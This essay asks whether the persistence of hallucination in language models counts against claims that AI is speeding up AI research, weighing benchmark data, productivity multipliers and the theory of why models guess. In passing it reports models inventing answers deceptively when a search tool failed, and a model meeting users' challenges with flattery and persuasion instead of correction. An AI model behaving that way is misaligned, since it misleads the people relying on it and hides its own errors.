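# Using the pace of fixing known AI flaws as evidence about AI-accelerated research

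## The argument from unfixed flaws and the claims it is used against

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes present false or unsupported statements as fact, which is usually called hallucination. In August 2023, the president of Jasper AI, a start-up that sells marketing firms access to several companies' models, told Fortune (2023) that the problem would not be easy to fix. In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) described tools that perhaps hallucinated less but still gave wrong answers in polished, confident language. A persistent flaw is a failure like this one, which has been publicly known for years and is still present in the best current models.

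Meanwhile, the companies that build these models have begun to report that AI speeds up their own research. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also reported a speedup. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace.

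### The argument and the people who make it

The argument from unfixed flaws concludes that AI has sped up research little or not at all, because models still make things up. The first company to sell a model that never did so would earn a great deal of money, since customers could rely on it without checking every line. Many able people therefore work on the problem, and their employers report that AI has multiplied how much they get done. If that were true, this flaw, which embarrasses the companies most, should have been among the first to be fixed.

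Anthropic's own account of AI progress strengthens the argument. The company writes that big new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the kind of work Claude now does well. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors (failures in the interface through which programs call one another) a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years. A sceptic can accept all this and still ask why AI's most notorious flaw has never improved that much in a month.

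Almost no published piece makes the full argument. Most use the premise about an unfixed flaw to dispute other claims. Tech Trenches' *The Country of Geniuses That Doesn't Exist* comes closest. It likens a language model to an aeroplane with faulty steering: "The steering wheel sometimes turns the wrong way, and nobody can fix it." It cites as evidence the industry's shift from talking about eliminating hallucinations to talking about managing uncertainty. But it disputes forecasts by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about what AI will achieve, and at most implies a conclusion about research speed.

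In *26 months of ridicule and failure*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, contrasts daily claims of "exponential progress" and tens of billions of dollars of investment with hallucinations that "are still with us". He also told Big Think that perhaps ten or a hundred times more money had not solved the problems of reliability and of telling facts from misinformation. Like the argument from unfixed flaws, this reasoning points to a large increase in input that has not produced a fix, but the input is money and the conclusion is about deep learning as a method. Cringely (2026), in *the permission slip*, makes a similar argument about scale, and reads Amodei as having promised that hallucinations would disappear once models were big enough.

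A complaint about a different flaw does contain the complete argument, with a known defect, a tool that supposedly makes it easy to fix, and no fix. Anthropic's desktop program for the Mac runs on Electron, a framework that packages a web page as an application. Gruber (2026) calls the program a "lazy Electron clunker" and asks why Anthropic does not prove how good its coding agent, Claude Code, is by having it write a decent native program.

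### Three claims, unequally exposed

The mildest claim people attack with this argument is that AI is already speeding up AI research. An unfixed flaw bears on this claim most directly, because both concern the present, but the timing weakens the inference. By Anthropic's count, code merged per engineer stayed flat through 2024, began to rise in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. Hallucination had been a public embarrassment for more than two years when the rise began, so most of the effort that failed to fix it was ordinary human effort. Doubling the pace of research for one year also adds only one extra year of work at the old rate. If a fix needed ten more years of work at that rate, nobody would notice the difference yet.

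A bolder claim is that AI will greatly speed up research within a few years. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that he now believes AI research "will be end-to-end automated". Hallucination counts against such a forecast in two ways. First, it is part of a track record, and slow repair in the past is some reason to expect slow repair later. Second, it is an obstacle to automation, because nobody can leave a long research project to a system that may invent a result halfway through and build on it. The second seems more serious. A forecaster can still answer that reliability is one of the things that will improve, in which case how fast hallucination is falling matters more than the fact that some remains.

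The third claim is that AI could enter a runaway feedback loop, also called an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI ever faster without further outside inputs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the proponents' case that, once AI automates AI research, such loops could overcome diminishing returns, the tendency of each further advance to take more effort than the last. METR's estimate made the idea more persuasive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, drew a similar conclusion about full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems design and build their own successors.

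Anthropic writes of recursive self-improvement that "We are not there yet". If the loop has not started, both believers and sceptics would expect models to still hallucinate at the end of 2026, so the flaw is poor evidence either way. It could matter as a bottleneck, an input that limits total progress however fast the other inputs become. If unreliability can be fixed only with a rare new idea that AI cannot supply, the loop would stall at that point.

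One can accept the mild claim and reject the extreme one, as Nathan Lambert does in Interconnects. His *Lossy self-improvement* holds that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff. The argument rests on friction in the research process and needs no premise about hallucination. A good argument against an intelligence explosion also does not refute the claim that AI is doubling research speed today.

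### Four meanings of "faster"

Both sides of this dispute quote multipliers that often measure different things. In a simplified example, a researcher spends half the week writing code and half on everything else, such as reading, choosing experiments and interpreting results. AI makes the coding eight times faster but doesn't speed up the other half.

| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
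| Task speed-up | How many times faster a person does a given task with AI than without it | 8 for coding, 1 for the rest |
| Researcher uplift | How many times faster researchers would have to work, without AI, to match what they achieve with it | about 2.8 |
| Research speed-up | How many times faster a laboratory's AI progress runs because of AI help, with compute held as it is | about 1.8 |
| Pace of progress | How fast models improve on a fixed measure, whatever the cause | about 1.5 times the old pace |

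Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, got from 8 to 2.8 with a standard economic formula in which research output is the product of code and other work, each raised to the power of its share of working time. If coding takes half of working time, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or 2.83, times the output. Using this formula means assuming that extra code can partly replace other work, as when a researcher runs a quick test instead of thinking a question through.

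The step from 2.83 to 1.8 accounts for compute, the chips on which researchers run their experiments. Researchers who work faster with the same chips end up waiting for experiments to run. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, in which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tries to define these terms, suggests raising researcher uplift to the power 0.55, and 2.83^0.55 is 1.77, or about 1.8. Redwood Research is unsure of the exponent and finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible.

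Larger training runs also improve models, even without research advances, and Redwood Research credits them with about a third of all progress. If training runs keep growing at their old rate, only the other two thirds accelerate, and the overall pace becomes ⅔ × 1.77 + ⅓, or about 1.5 times the old rate. If the contribution from training runs also doubles, the pace rises to about 1.85 times the old rate, although AI is helping no more than before. So AI's contribution cannot be determined from the measured pace alone. As Cotra explains, the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy requires both that progress reach twice the best earlier rate and that AI, rather than extra compute, plausibly be the cause.

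Anthropic's eightfold figure measures the rise in lines of merged code, which is none of these four quantities, and the company says it almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. The fourfold figure is less clear. When a figure of that size appeared in the report accompanying Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, Redwood Research objected that nobody could tell what it measured, and guessed that researcher uplift was closer to 1.55. This confusion makes the argument from unfixed flaws seem stronger than it is. Someone who mistakes "eight times" for the pace of progress will expect eight years' worth of fixes in one year, when the example yields a year and a half's worth.

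### From faster tasks to a repaired flaw

The argument depends on a chain with four links:

1. AI makes individual tasks faster.
2. Faster tasks lead to more research.
3. More research makes models improve faster in general.
4. General improvement repairs this particular flaw.

Sceptics infer from an unfixed flaw that AI has not sped up the work. But the flaw shows only that some step leading to a fix failed, and that step need not be the speed-up. For example, two writers disagree about why Claude's Mac app uses Electron instead of being native, and only the first takes this flaw as evidence about AI's abilities. Breunig (2026), in *Why is Claude an Electron App?*, attributes it to the limits of coding agents, which handle the first 90% of a program well but leave edge cases and long-term maintenance as slow work that needs a human. tonsky, in *Claude is an Electron App because we've lost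 native*, rejects that explanation and says that a native app has nothing to offer, so nobody has a reason to write one.

Even on single tasks, people can believe AI is speeding them up when it isn't. Kwa mentions a 2025 METR trial in which open-source programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The programmers used older tools and had less practice with them, so the result does not carry over to Anthropic in 2026, but it is a reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

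Tasks can also get faster without research output rising much. AI may write more lines of code than a person would for the same function. People may also ask it for things they would never have bothered to write themselves. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of every dependency between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. AI has also not taken over all of the work. Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, and expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

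The limits on compute from the example and diminishing returns both make it harder to turn more research into better models. A laboratory that does twice as much research may find that the next improvement takes twice as much work.

The last step of the argument is probably the weakest, because general progress in AI need not reduce hallucination at all. METR's doubling rests largely on tasks with a clear goal and a result that can be scored, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it is unclear how far the finding extends to messier work. According to *Why AI is still making things up* (Axios, 2025), AI makers could do more against hallucination but were putting speed and scale first. That undercuts the premise that financial incentives must already have produced the best available effort. Some customers don't even want hallucinations eliminated. Jasper's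 president called them "an added bonus" for marketing clients looking for ideas.

Axios reported in the same article that some researchers think hallucination will never be fully fixed because it is inherent to how generative AI works. If they are right, hallucination would persist with or without a tenfold speed-up in research, so its persistence would not be evidence about the speed of research.

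### How much an unfixed flaw can show

That last case follows from a general rule that an observation supports one claim over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first claim than under the second. The likelihood ratio measures this difference. It is the probability of the observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the observation is not evidence either way. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more the observation counts against the claim.

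Models still hallucinate at the end of 2026. How much this counts against the claim that AI is now speeding up research substantially depends on how much less likely a speed-up would have made it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hallucination had a 90% chance of lasting this long without a speed-up and an 80% chance with one. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, so someone who began at even odds should lower their confidence in the claim from 50% to 47%. If the chance with a speed-up were instead 30%, the ratio would be one third and their confidence should fall to 25%. Sceptics and believers agree that models still hallucinate but disagree about how likely that would be with a speed-up, which depends on how hard hallucination is to fix and how long the speed-up has lasted.

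Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In the book's online supplement, *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025) grants the sceptic's premises almost word for word: a fix would be "quite lucrative", and "Many people are working on it". It also grants that hallucination holds AI back, since building a moon rocket takes long chains of thought with very few errors.

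Yudkowsky and Soares then decline to draw the conclusion. They say they do not know whether several years of failure mean that the problem is especially hard and could delay AI for years more, or whether, with so many people working on it, someone will soon find the insight that solves it. In the second case, if reliability is the last missing piece, AI could cross a critical threshold at once. Marcus, from the other camp, is also uncertain about dates, telling Communications of the ACM that a better idea "could come tomorrow or it might take a decade or more".

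Their case depends on neither reading, because it requires only that someone eventually builds more reliable AI, whether from slightly altered language models or something entirely new. That claim sets no date, so three or four years of hallucination are about as likely if it is true as if it is false, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The same defence does not apply to claims that research is faster today or will be automated within a few years, because those claims specify a time.

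## Measuring how fast hallucination is being reduced

The statement that models still hallucinate is true whether they invent half their answers or one in ten thousand. Weighing it against a claim about research speed at a particular date requires an error rate tracked from one model to the next.

Such a series means little unless the test, the class of model, the tools and the scoring stay the same. Results on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand factual questions with short answers, show how easily a comparison can mislead. OpenAI publishes its results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. In the April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025), o3 answered 51% of the questions wrongly. Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) put o3 at 46%, with a note that figures for older models come from their latest versions. In the same card, gpt-5-thinking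 was wrong on 40%, which is 11 points better than o3's result in the April card but only 6 points better than its result in the later one.

The small version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer about half of the questions, got 26% wrong and got only 22% right. Comparing its error rate alone with the April figure for o3 would be misleading, because it would suggest that OpenAI had halved errors in one summer.

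Search tools can make a larger difference than either. OpenAI also had models write long factual answers and used o3 with a browser to check every claim. In biographies, o3 got 24.2% of its claims wrong without browsing and 5.7% with it, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Comparing an old model without search to a new one with it would mostly measure the effect of search.

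### The reversal of 2025

The best-known hallucination figures come from PersonQA, OpenAI's in-house set of questions about people. In its April 2025 system card, OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions and the smaller o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. Tangermann, in *The AI Industry Has a Huge Problem*, took this as a sign that hallucination was getting worse as models got smarter. Willison (2025) was not sure the result deserved dozens of headlines, because OpenAI had apparently shared no details of the test.

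OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, which leads to both more correct claims and more false ones. Its figures support this explanation. o1 got 47% of the questions right and o3 got 59%. If the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of the whole test, o1 answered 63 of every 100 questions and o3 answered 92. Of the 29 extra answers, 12 were right and 17 were wrong.

Whether o3 was a step back from o1 therefore depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. With no penalty, o3 scores 59 and o1 scores 47. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, o1 scores 31 and o3 scores 26. o4-mini, with 36% right and 48% wrong, scores below o1 under both rules, which OpenAI had expected because small models know less.

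The GPT-5 card's section on hallucination left PersonQA out, so that series stops at its most embarrassing point. SimpleQA continues for one more generation:

| Model, without web access | Card | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | April 2025 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| o3, measured again | August 2025 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
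| o4-mini, measured again | August 2025 | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking | August 2025 | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | August 2025 | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The recovery was much larger on longer answers. OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 on three sets of open-ended prompts, with or without browsing. On prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, the share of its claims containing an error was 65% lower than o3's. But part of this improvement only reversed o3's increase in errors. In biographies written without browsing, the older GPT-4o got 5.6% of its claims wrong, less than a quarter of o3's rate, while gpt-5-thinking got 3.7% wrong, a modest improvement over GPT-4o.

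Error rates did not fall steadily across the next releases either. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%* gives OpenAI's figures for the share of responses with at least one major error: 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI then changed the test again. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported that Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a mistake. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use, so the results cannot extend the older series. The comparison may also favor Astra. If some of the flagged mistakes were Sol's, the test includes conversations chosen because Sol got them wrong, but none chosen because Astra did.

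Newer SimpleQA results use a revised set of questions, SimpleQA Verified. In *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, hugobowne reports that the 2026 model answered 70.2% of these questions correctly. That is well above gpt-5-thinking's 55% on the original set, but the figure doesn't show how many of the remaining questions the model got wrong and how many it declined to answer.

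### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucination to how developers train and grade models. They show that a base model, which is pretrained to imitate the statistics of a huge collection of text, will make errors even if every sentence in that collection is true.

The proof compares writing with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. The sorting test is an even mix of true statements and plausible false ones. Any base model can take it, because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement is classified as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements.

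A model can fail this test by accepting false statements. It then gives each of them a noticeable probability, and will sometimes write them. It can also fail by rejecting true statements. It has then put too little probability on the truth, and most of the missing probability goes to falsehoods, because there are far more of them. Since true and false statements each make up only half of the sorting test, a failure of either kind has half the weight there that it has in the model's own writing. That is where the factor of two comes from in the result:

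error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. The last term, δ, is the gap between the probability the model gives the accepted statements and their real share of the text, so it measures how badly calibrated the model is. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If nothing in the text distinguishes someone's real birthday from other dates, sorting right dates from wrong ones is no better than tossing a coin. The formula then implies that nearly every date the base model writes for that person will be wrong.

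For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues estimate a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen once is an estimate of how much the text leaves out, a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

Better models do remove other errors, which arise because a model is too weak for the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and counted one D. General progress in AI can fix such miscounts, but it cannot enable a model to know a birthday that its training text never mentions.

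After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to make it hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading works against this goal. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing when it is unsure.

Under right-or-wrong grading, a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing. If a model is 30% sure of an answer, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so the model should guess, as it should at any confidence above zero.

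Kalai and colleagues propose instead that each question state a confidence threshold, t, and that a wrong answer lose t/(1−t) points. With t at 0.75, the deduction is 3 points, although the paper prints 2. A guess at 30% confidence then has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8 points, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

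OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the same point with the SimpleQA results for two small models. Under right-or-wrong grading, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by 24 correct answers per hundred questions to 22. With a deduction of 3 points for each wrong answer, o4-mini scores −201 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −56. The newer model makes two thirds fewer errors, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen a slight decline.

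### What the inevitability proofs cover

Amr Awadallah, the chief executive of the AI company Vectara, told The New York Times in 2025 that models "will always hallucinate" (quoted in Tangermann). Mathematics seems to support him. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, proved an early version of the result about birthdays.

But the theorem is about calibrated base models, and a model doesn't have to stay calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. This is consistent with their formula, in which a model that makes no errors must have a large δ, meaning that its probabilities don't match those of its training text. Training after the base stage often causes such a mismatch anyway.

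These proofs also use the word "hallucinate" in an unusual sense. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same framework, explains that the framework treats a statement as true only if it is in the source of the training text. In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is a correct new theorem. The original proof is therefore about new statements, whether or not they are true, although Kalai and colleagues extend the bound to plausible falsehoods.

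A better argument that hallucination is inevitable concerns what a model loses by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The trade-off also appears in practice. On ECLeKTic, a deliberately hard set of questions in twelve languages, hugobowne reports that Claude Mythos Preview gave wrong answers to only 12.1% but said it was unsure on 55.2%, which leaves at most a third answered correctly. Customers would not pay much for a model that did this on everyday questions.

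A developer can have a model that never hallucinates or one that answers most hard questions, but probably not both. Progress would therefore show up as fewer wrong answers with no drop in right ones.

### A test that deducts points for wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, can be used to track both quantities. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering, taken from authoritative academic and industry sources. A model gains one point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for abstaining. This is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with the threshold at 50%. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0.

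The firm also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did *not* get right. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, mistakenly describes it as a share of all answers. The article reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which cannot both be shares of the same total because they add up to more than 100%. Under the correct definition, the model was wrong on 88% of the remaining 46% of questions, or about 40% of all questions.

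At the launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were wrong more often than right. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored slightly above 0. Subtracting a model's net score from its accuracy gives the share of questions it answered wrongly, and that makes it possible to follow the errors of leading models through the following year:

| Period and model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
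|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus | about a third | about a third | just above 0 | 48% |
| Early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56% | 40% | 16 | about 90% |
| Early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 33 | about 50% |
| Spring 2026, GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 20 | about 85% |
| Summer 2026, Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 43 | about 65% |
| September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 43 | about 75% |
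| November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1 of the test) | 79% | 12% | 67 | about 55% |

Artificial Analysis published the 2026 figures, first in editions of its leaderboard from early in the year, spring, summer and September, and finally in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. GPT-6 Astra led narrowly in September, with a net score of 44.

The second of Google's two models in early 2026 knew about as much as its immediate predecessor but gave little more than half as many wrong answers, because it abstained far more often. Such a quick reduction without added knowledge suggests that the errors had persisted until then because reducing them was not a priority.

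Anthropic's models improved in another way. Nearly all of the improvement from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 came from knowing more. Fable 5 failed to answer 35% of the questions correctly, and Fable 5.2 failed on 21%. When they did not know the answer, they gave a wrong one more than half the time, much as Claude 4.1 Opus had a year earlier. If Fable 5.2 had guessed as readily as Fable 5, the share of questions answered wrongly would still have fallen from 22% to about 13%.

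Google has since taken abstention much further. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon each have a hallucination rate of 4%, so they almost always abstain or answer only partly when they cannot give the right answer. Neither is among the top three by net score, so neither can have answered more than about 65% of the questions correctly. By this measure, someone who mainly wants to avoid errors would choose a different model from someone who mainly wants answers.

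A model with almost no knowledge can reach a low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question, so a low rate alone is no achievement. In summer 2026, the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

### Supplied documents and invented citations

Recall tests measure what a model has stored. Many businesses instead give the model a document and ask about it. A hallucination is then a statement that the document does not support. Vectara has run a public leaderboard for this kind of hallucination since 2023. Each model summarises a set of articles, and software checks the summaries for unsupported statements. FACTS, from Google DeepMind, uses other language models to judge whether an answer keeps to its source.

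Errors by the checker affect both approaches. Vectara's own paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), reports that specialised detectors and language models acting as judges still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately. A small change in a model's score may therefore come from the checker rather than the model.

In late 2025 Vectara also switched to a harder set of articles, meant to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A trend line from 2023 to 2026 would therefore combine results from two different tests. A rise in hallucination rates at the switch would reflect the harder articles, and the models might still have been improving. Vectara's leaderboard is useful for choosing between models of the same date, but it cannot show whether hallucination was being reduced faster in 2026 than in 2024.

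Invented citations are the hallucinations most often reported in the news, but nobody has a reliable rate for them. The legal expert Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions in which lawyers relied on hallucinated material, and Axios counted more than 30 entries for May 2025. That month, the US health department issued a report that cited nonexistent studies. A year later, Axios reported that The New York Times had found several invented or misattributed quotes in a book about AI and truth.

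Court filings with invented citations show that the flaw persists, but not how fast it is shrinking, because nobody knows how many citations models supplied in total. If lawyers used AI four times as much and models invented citations half as often, the number of these filings would double. The share that gets caught also changes, since judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for.

A legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, could eventually provide the missing measure of how fast hallucination is being reduced. Its current version has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice, and Artificial Analysis checks every document a model produces against the source material. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets all other criteria. This grading resembles how a court treats a brief much more than a quiz on stored facts does.

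### How the rate can mislead

Benchmarks get harder as models improve, because a test that every model passes cannot distinguish between them. Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience left out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the original. Anyone who combined the two sets of scores without knowing this would conclude that those models had got worse.

The questions can also be faulty. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used tests, from 2% of one mathematics set to 42% of another. On a test with many invalid questions, a good model's measured error rate will stop falling before it reaches zero, because some of the errors counted are faults in the questions.

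Graders also make mistakes. OpenAI used a language model with web access to find false claims in GPT-5's answers, and human reviewers agreed with it on 75% of claims. Where they disagreed, OpenAI found that the model had usually caught more errors than the reviewers. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a more capable model for grading several tests and recalculated its published scores. Most models' scores on the firm's overall index changed by less than a point, though one rose by 2.7. Changes of that size are too small to explain a fall in the error rate from 22% to 12%, but they could explain many of the differences between models ranked next to each other on a leaderboard.

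Some entries combine answers from more than one model. Anthropic's safety filters make Claude Fable 5 refuse certain questions, and testers can have an older model answer those instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with this fallback and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The Fable scores on AA-Omniscience also include a fallback, so they reflect what a customer gets but are less reliable evidence of how much one model improves on another.

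Search tools reduce errors without making the underlying model less prone to guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful, and that search does not help with a miscount. A developer could therefore report a low error rate with browsing even if the model still made up answers that it could not find on the web. The GPT-5 card reports a test of something similar, in which OpenAI deliberately broke the browsing tool and recorded how often models gave deceptive responses, such as inventing an answer. o3 gave deceptive responses in 61% of cases and gpt-5-thinking in 11%. In a related OpenAI test in September 2026, with no search tool available, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

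A model that makes fewer errors can do more harm if the remaining ones are harder to notice. Suppose that an older model made ten errors per hundred answers and users caught eight, while a newer one makes four and users catch one. The error rate has fallen by 60%, but three errors now go unnoticed instead of two. This worry is common. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Axios that it is no comfort to hear that most of an iceberg is under water. Axios also cites a Harvard study in which consultants challenged a model's mistakes and the model responded with more persuasion, including flattery, instead of a correction.

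Readers' failure to notice errors matters for people who use AI, but much less for measuring research speed. A developer who has cut errors by 60% has made that improvement even if readers miss the errors that remain. This failure does help explain why the public impression of hallucination can stay the same or worsen while every measured rate is falling.

### Whether repair has quickened since late 2025

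Progress on recall was slow before late 2025. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers from OpenAI's main reasoning models fell from 44% with o1 to 40% with gpt-5-thinking, after rising with o3. On longer answers, the gains were large relative to o3 but modest relative to GPT-4o.

On AA-Omniscience, the best model's wrong answers fell from about a third of all questions in November 2025 to 12% a year later. The true fall is probably larger, since the 12% figure comes from the harder version of the test. Artificial Analysis also found that 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on its public questions than on its private ones, so the improvement doesn't appear to come from developers training on the public questions.

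Hallucination is therefore probably being reduced faster than before. The comparison is rough, because the SimpleQA results cover one company's models, while the AA-Omniscience results use the best model from any company, and the two benchmarks ask different questions. AA-Omniscience also began only in November 2025, so it has no earlier trend for comparison.

The improvement came in jumps. After Gemini 3.1 Pro brought wrong answers down to 22%, the leading Claude models were still at 22% in summer and 24% in September, while Anthropic's engineers were merging code faster than ever. Then Fable 5.2 roughly halved the share of wrong answers in one release. If AI-assisted research caused that drop, its effect took most of a year to appear in this measure, and a single release is not enough to establish a new pace.

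Both of the big jumps can be explained without faster research. Google's came from a model that abstained more, as Kalai and colleagues had predicted would happen once tests stopped rewarding guesses. AA-Omniscience is now one of nine tests in the overall ranking described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so a developer who wants to lead that ranking has a reason to discourage guessing. Anthropic's came mostly from a model that knew more, and Artificial Analysis has found that larger models tend to know more. A bigger training run could have produced much of that gain even if AI had not helped Anthropic's researchers at all.

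## Choosing a fair set of flaws to track

Hallucination became the standard example of slow repair because models still do it. People don't make the same argument from the malformed hands that image generators drew in 2022, because those have become rare. Anyone who lists AI's best-known old flaws in December 2026 will tend to leave out the ones that have disappeared, which will make it look as if developers don't fix known flaws.

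Suppose critics named twenty flaws in 2020, and developers have since fixed twelve, reduced five and made no progress on three. A list of the old flaws people still complain about would include at most eight of the twenty, none of them fixed, even though developers have fixed 60% of the original list. To avoid this error, an evaluator has to score every item on a list published years ago, including the flaws people have forgotten.

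Retesting only the old failures causes the opposite error. In August 2020, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, on everyday common sense. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020) lists the results of 157 runs on about 80 prompts. Two years later, the blogger Scott Alexander retried six of the prompts that GPT-3 had failed on an improved version. The newer model got four right and one wrong, and gave one questionable answer.

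Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that Alexander "could only detect improvement, not deterioration". They reran 80 prompts from the old list, including ones GPT-3 had not failed the first time. Successes rose from 45% to 50% and failures fell from 45% to 40%, a change small enough to be due to chance. When asked how many frogs are on a log if two of six leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020, but the 2022 version answered five.

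Chance alone can make a retest of old failures look like progress, because language models answer differently from run to run. If a model gets each of 100 questions right half the time, it will miss about 50 of them on the first try. On a second try at those 50, it will get about 25 right, even though the model hasn't changed.

Davis and Marcus used a strict pass mark, though, which can also hide improvement. They noticed that the 2022 version gave far fewer "risibly bizarre" answers and made subtler errors, but they counted both kinds of error as failures.

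### What became of the old complaints

Nobody seems to have rerun the full GPT-3 list on a 2025 or 2026 model, but smaller retests suggest that specific failures often disappear with the next generation. Marcus had published examples of GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, failing to follow simple sequences of events. A LessWrong user tried them on GPT-3 and reported in *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* that it handled all of them well. Later, Marcus asked for a table of every US state with its population, area and median household income. Benjamin Todd's *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* found that GPT-4o left out some states while OpenAI's o1 listed all fifty. The flaw was already absent from a model that anyone could use for $20 a month, so a fair score must come from the best model available on the date in question.

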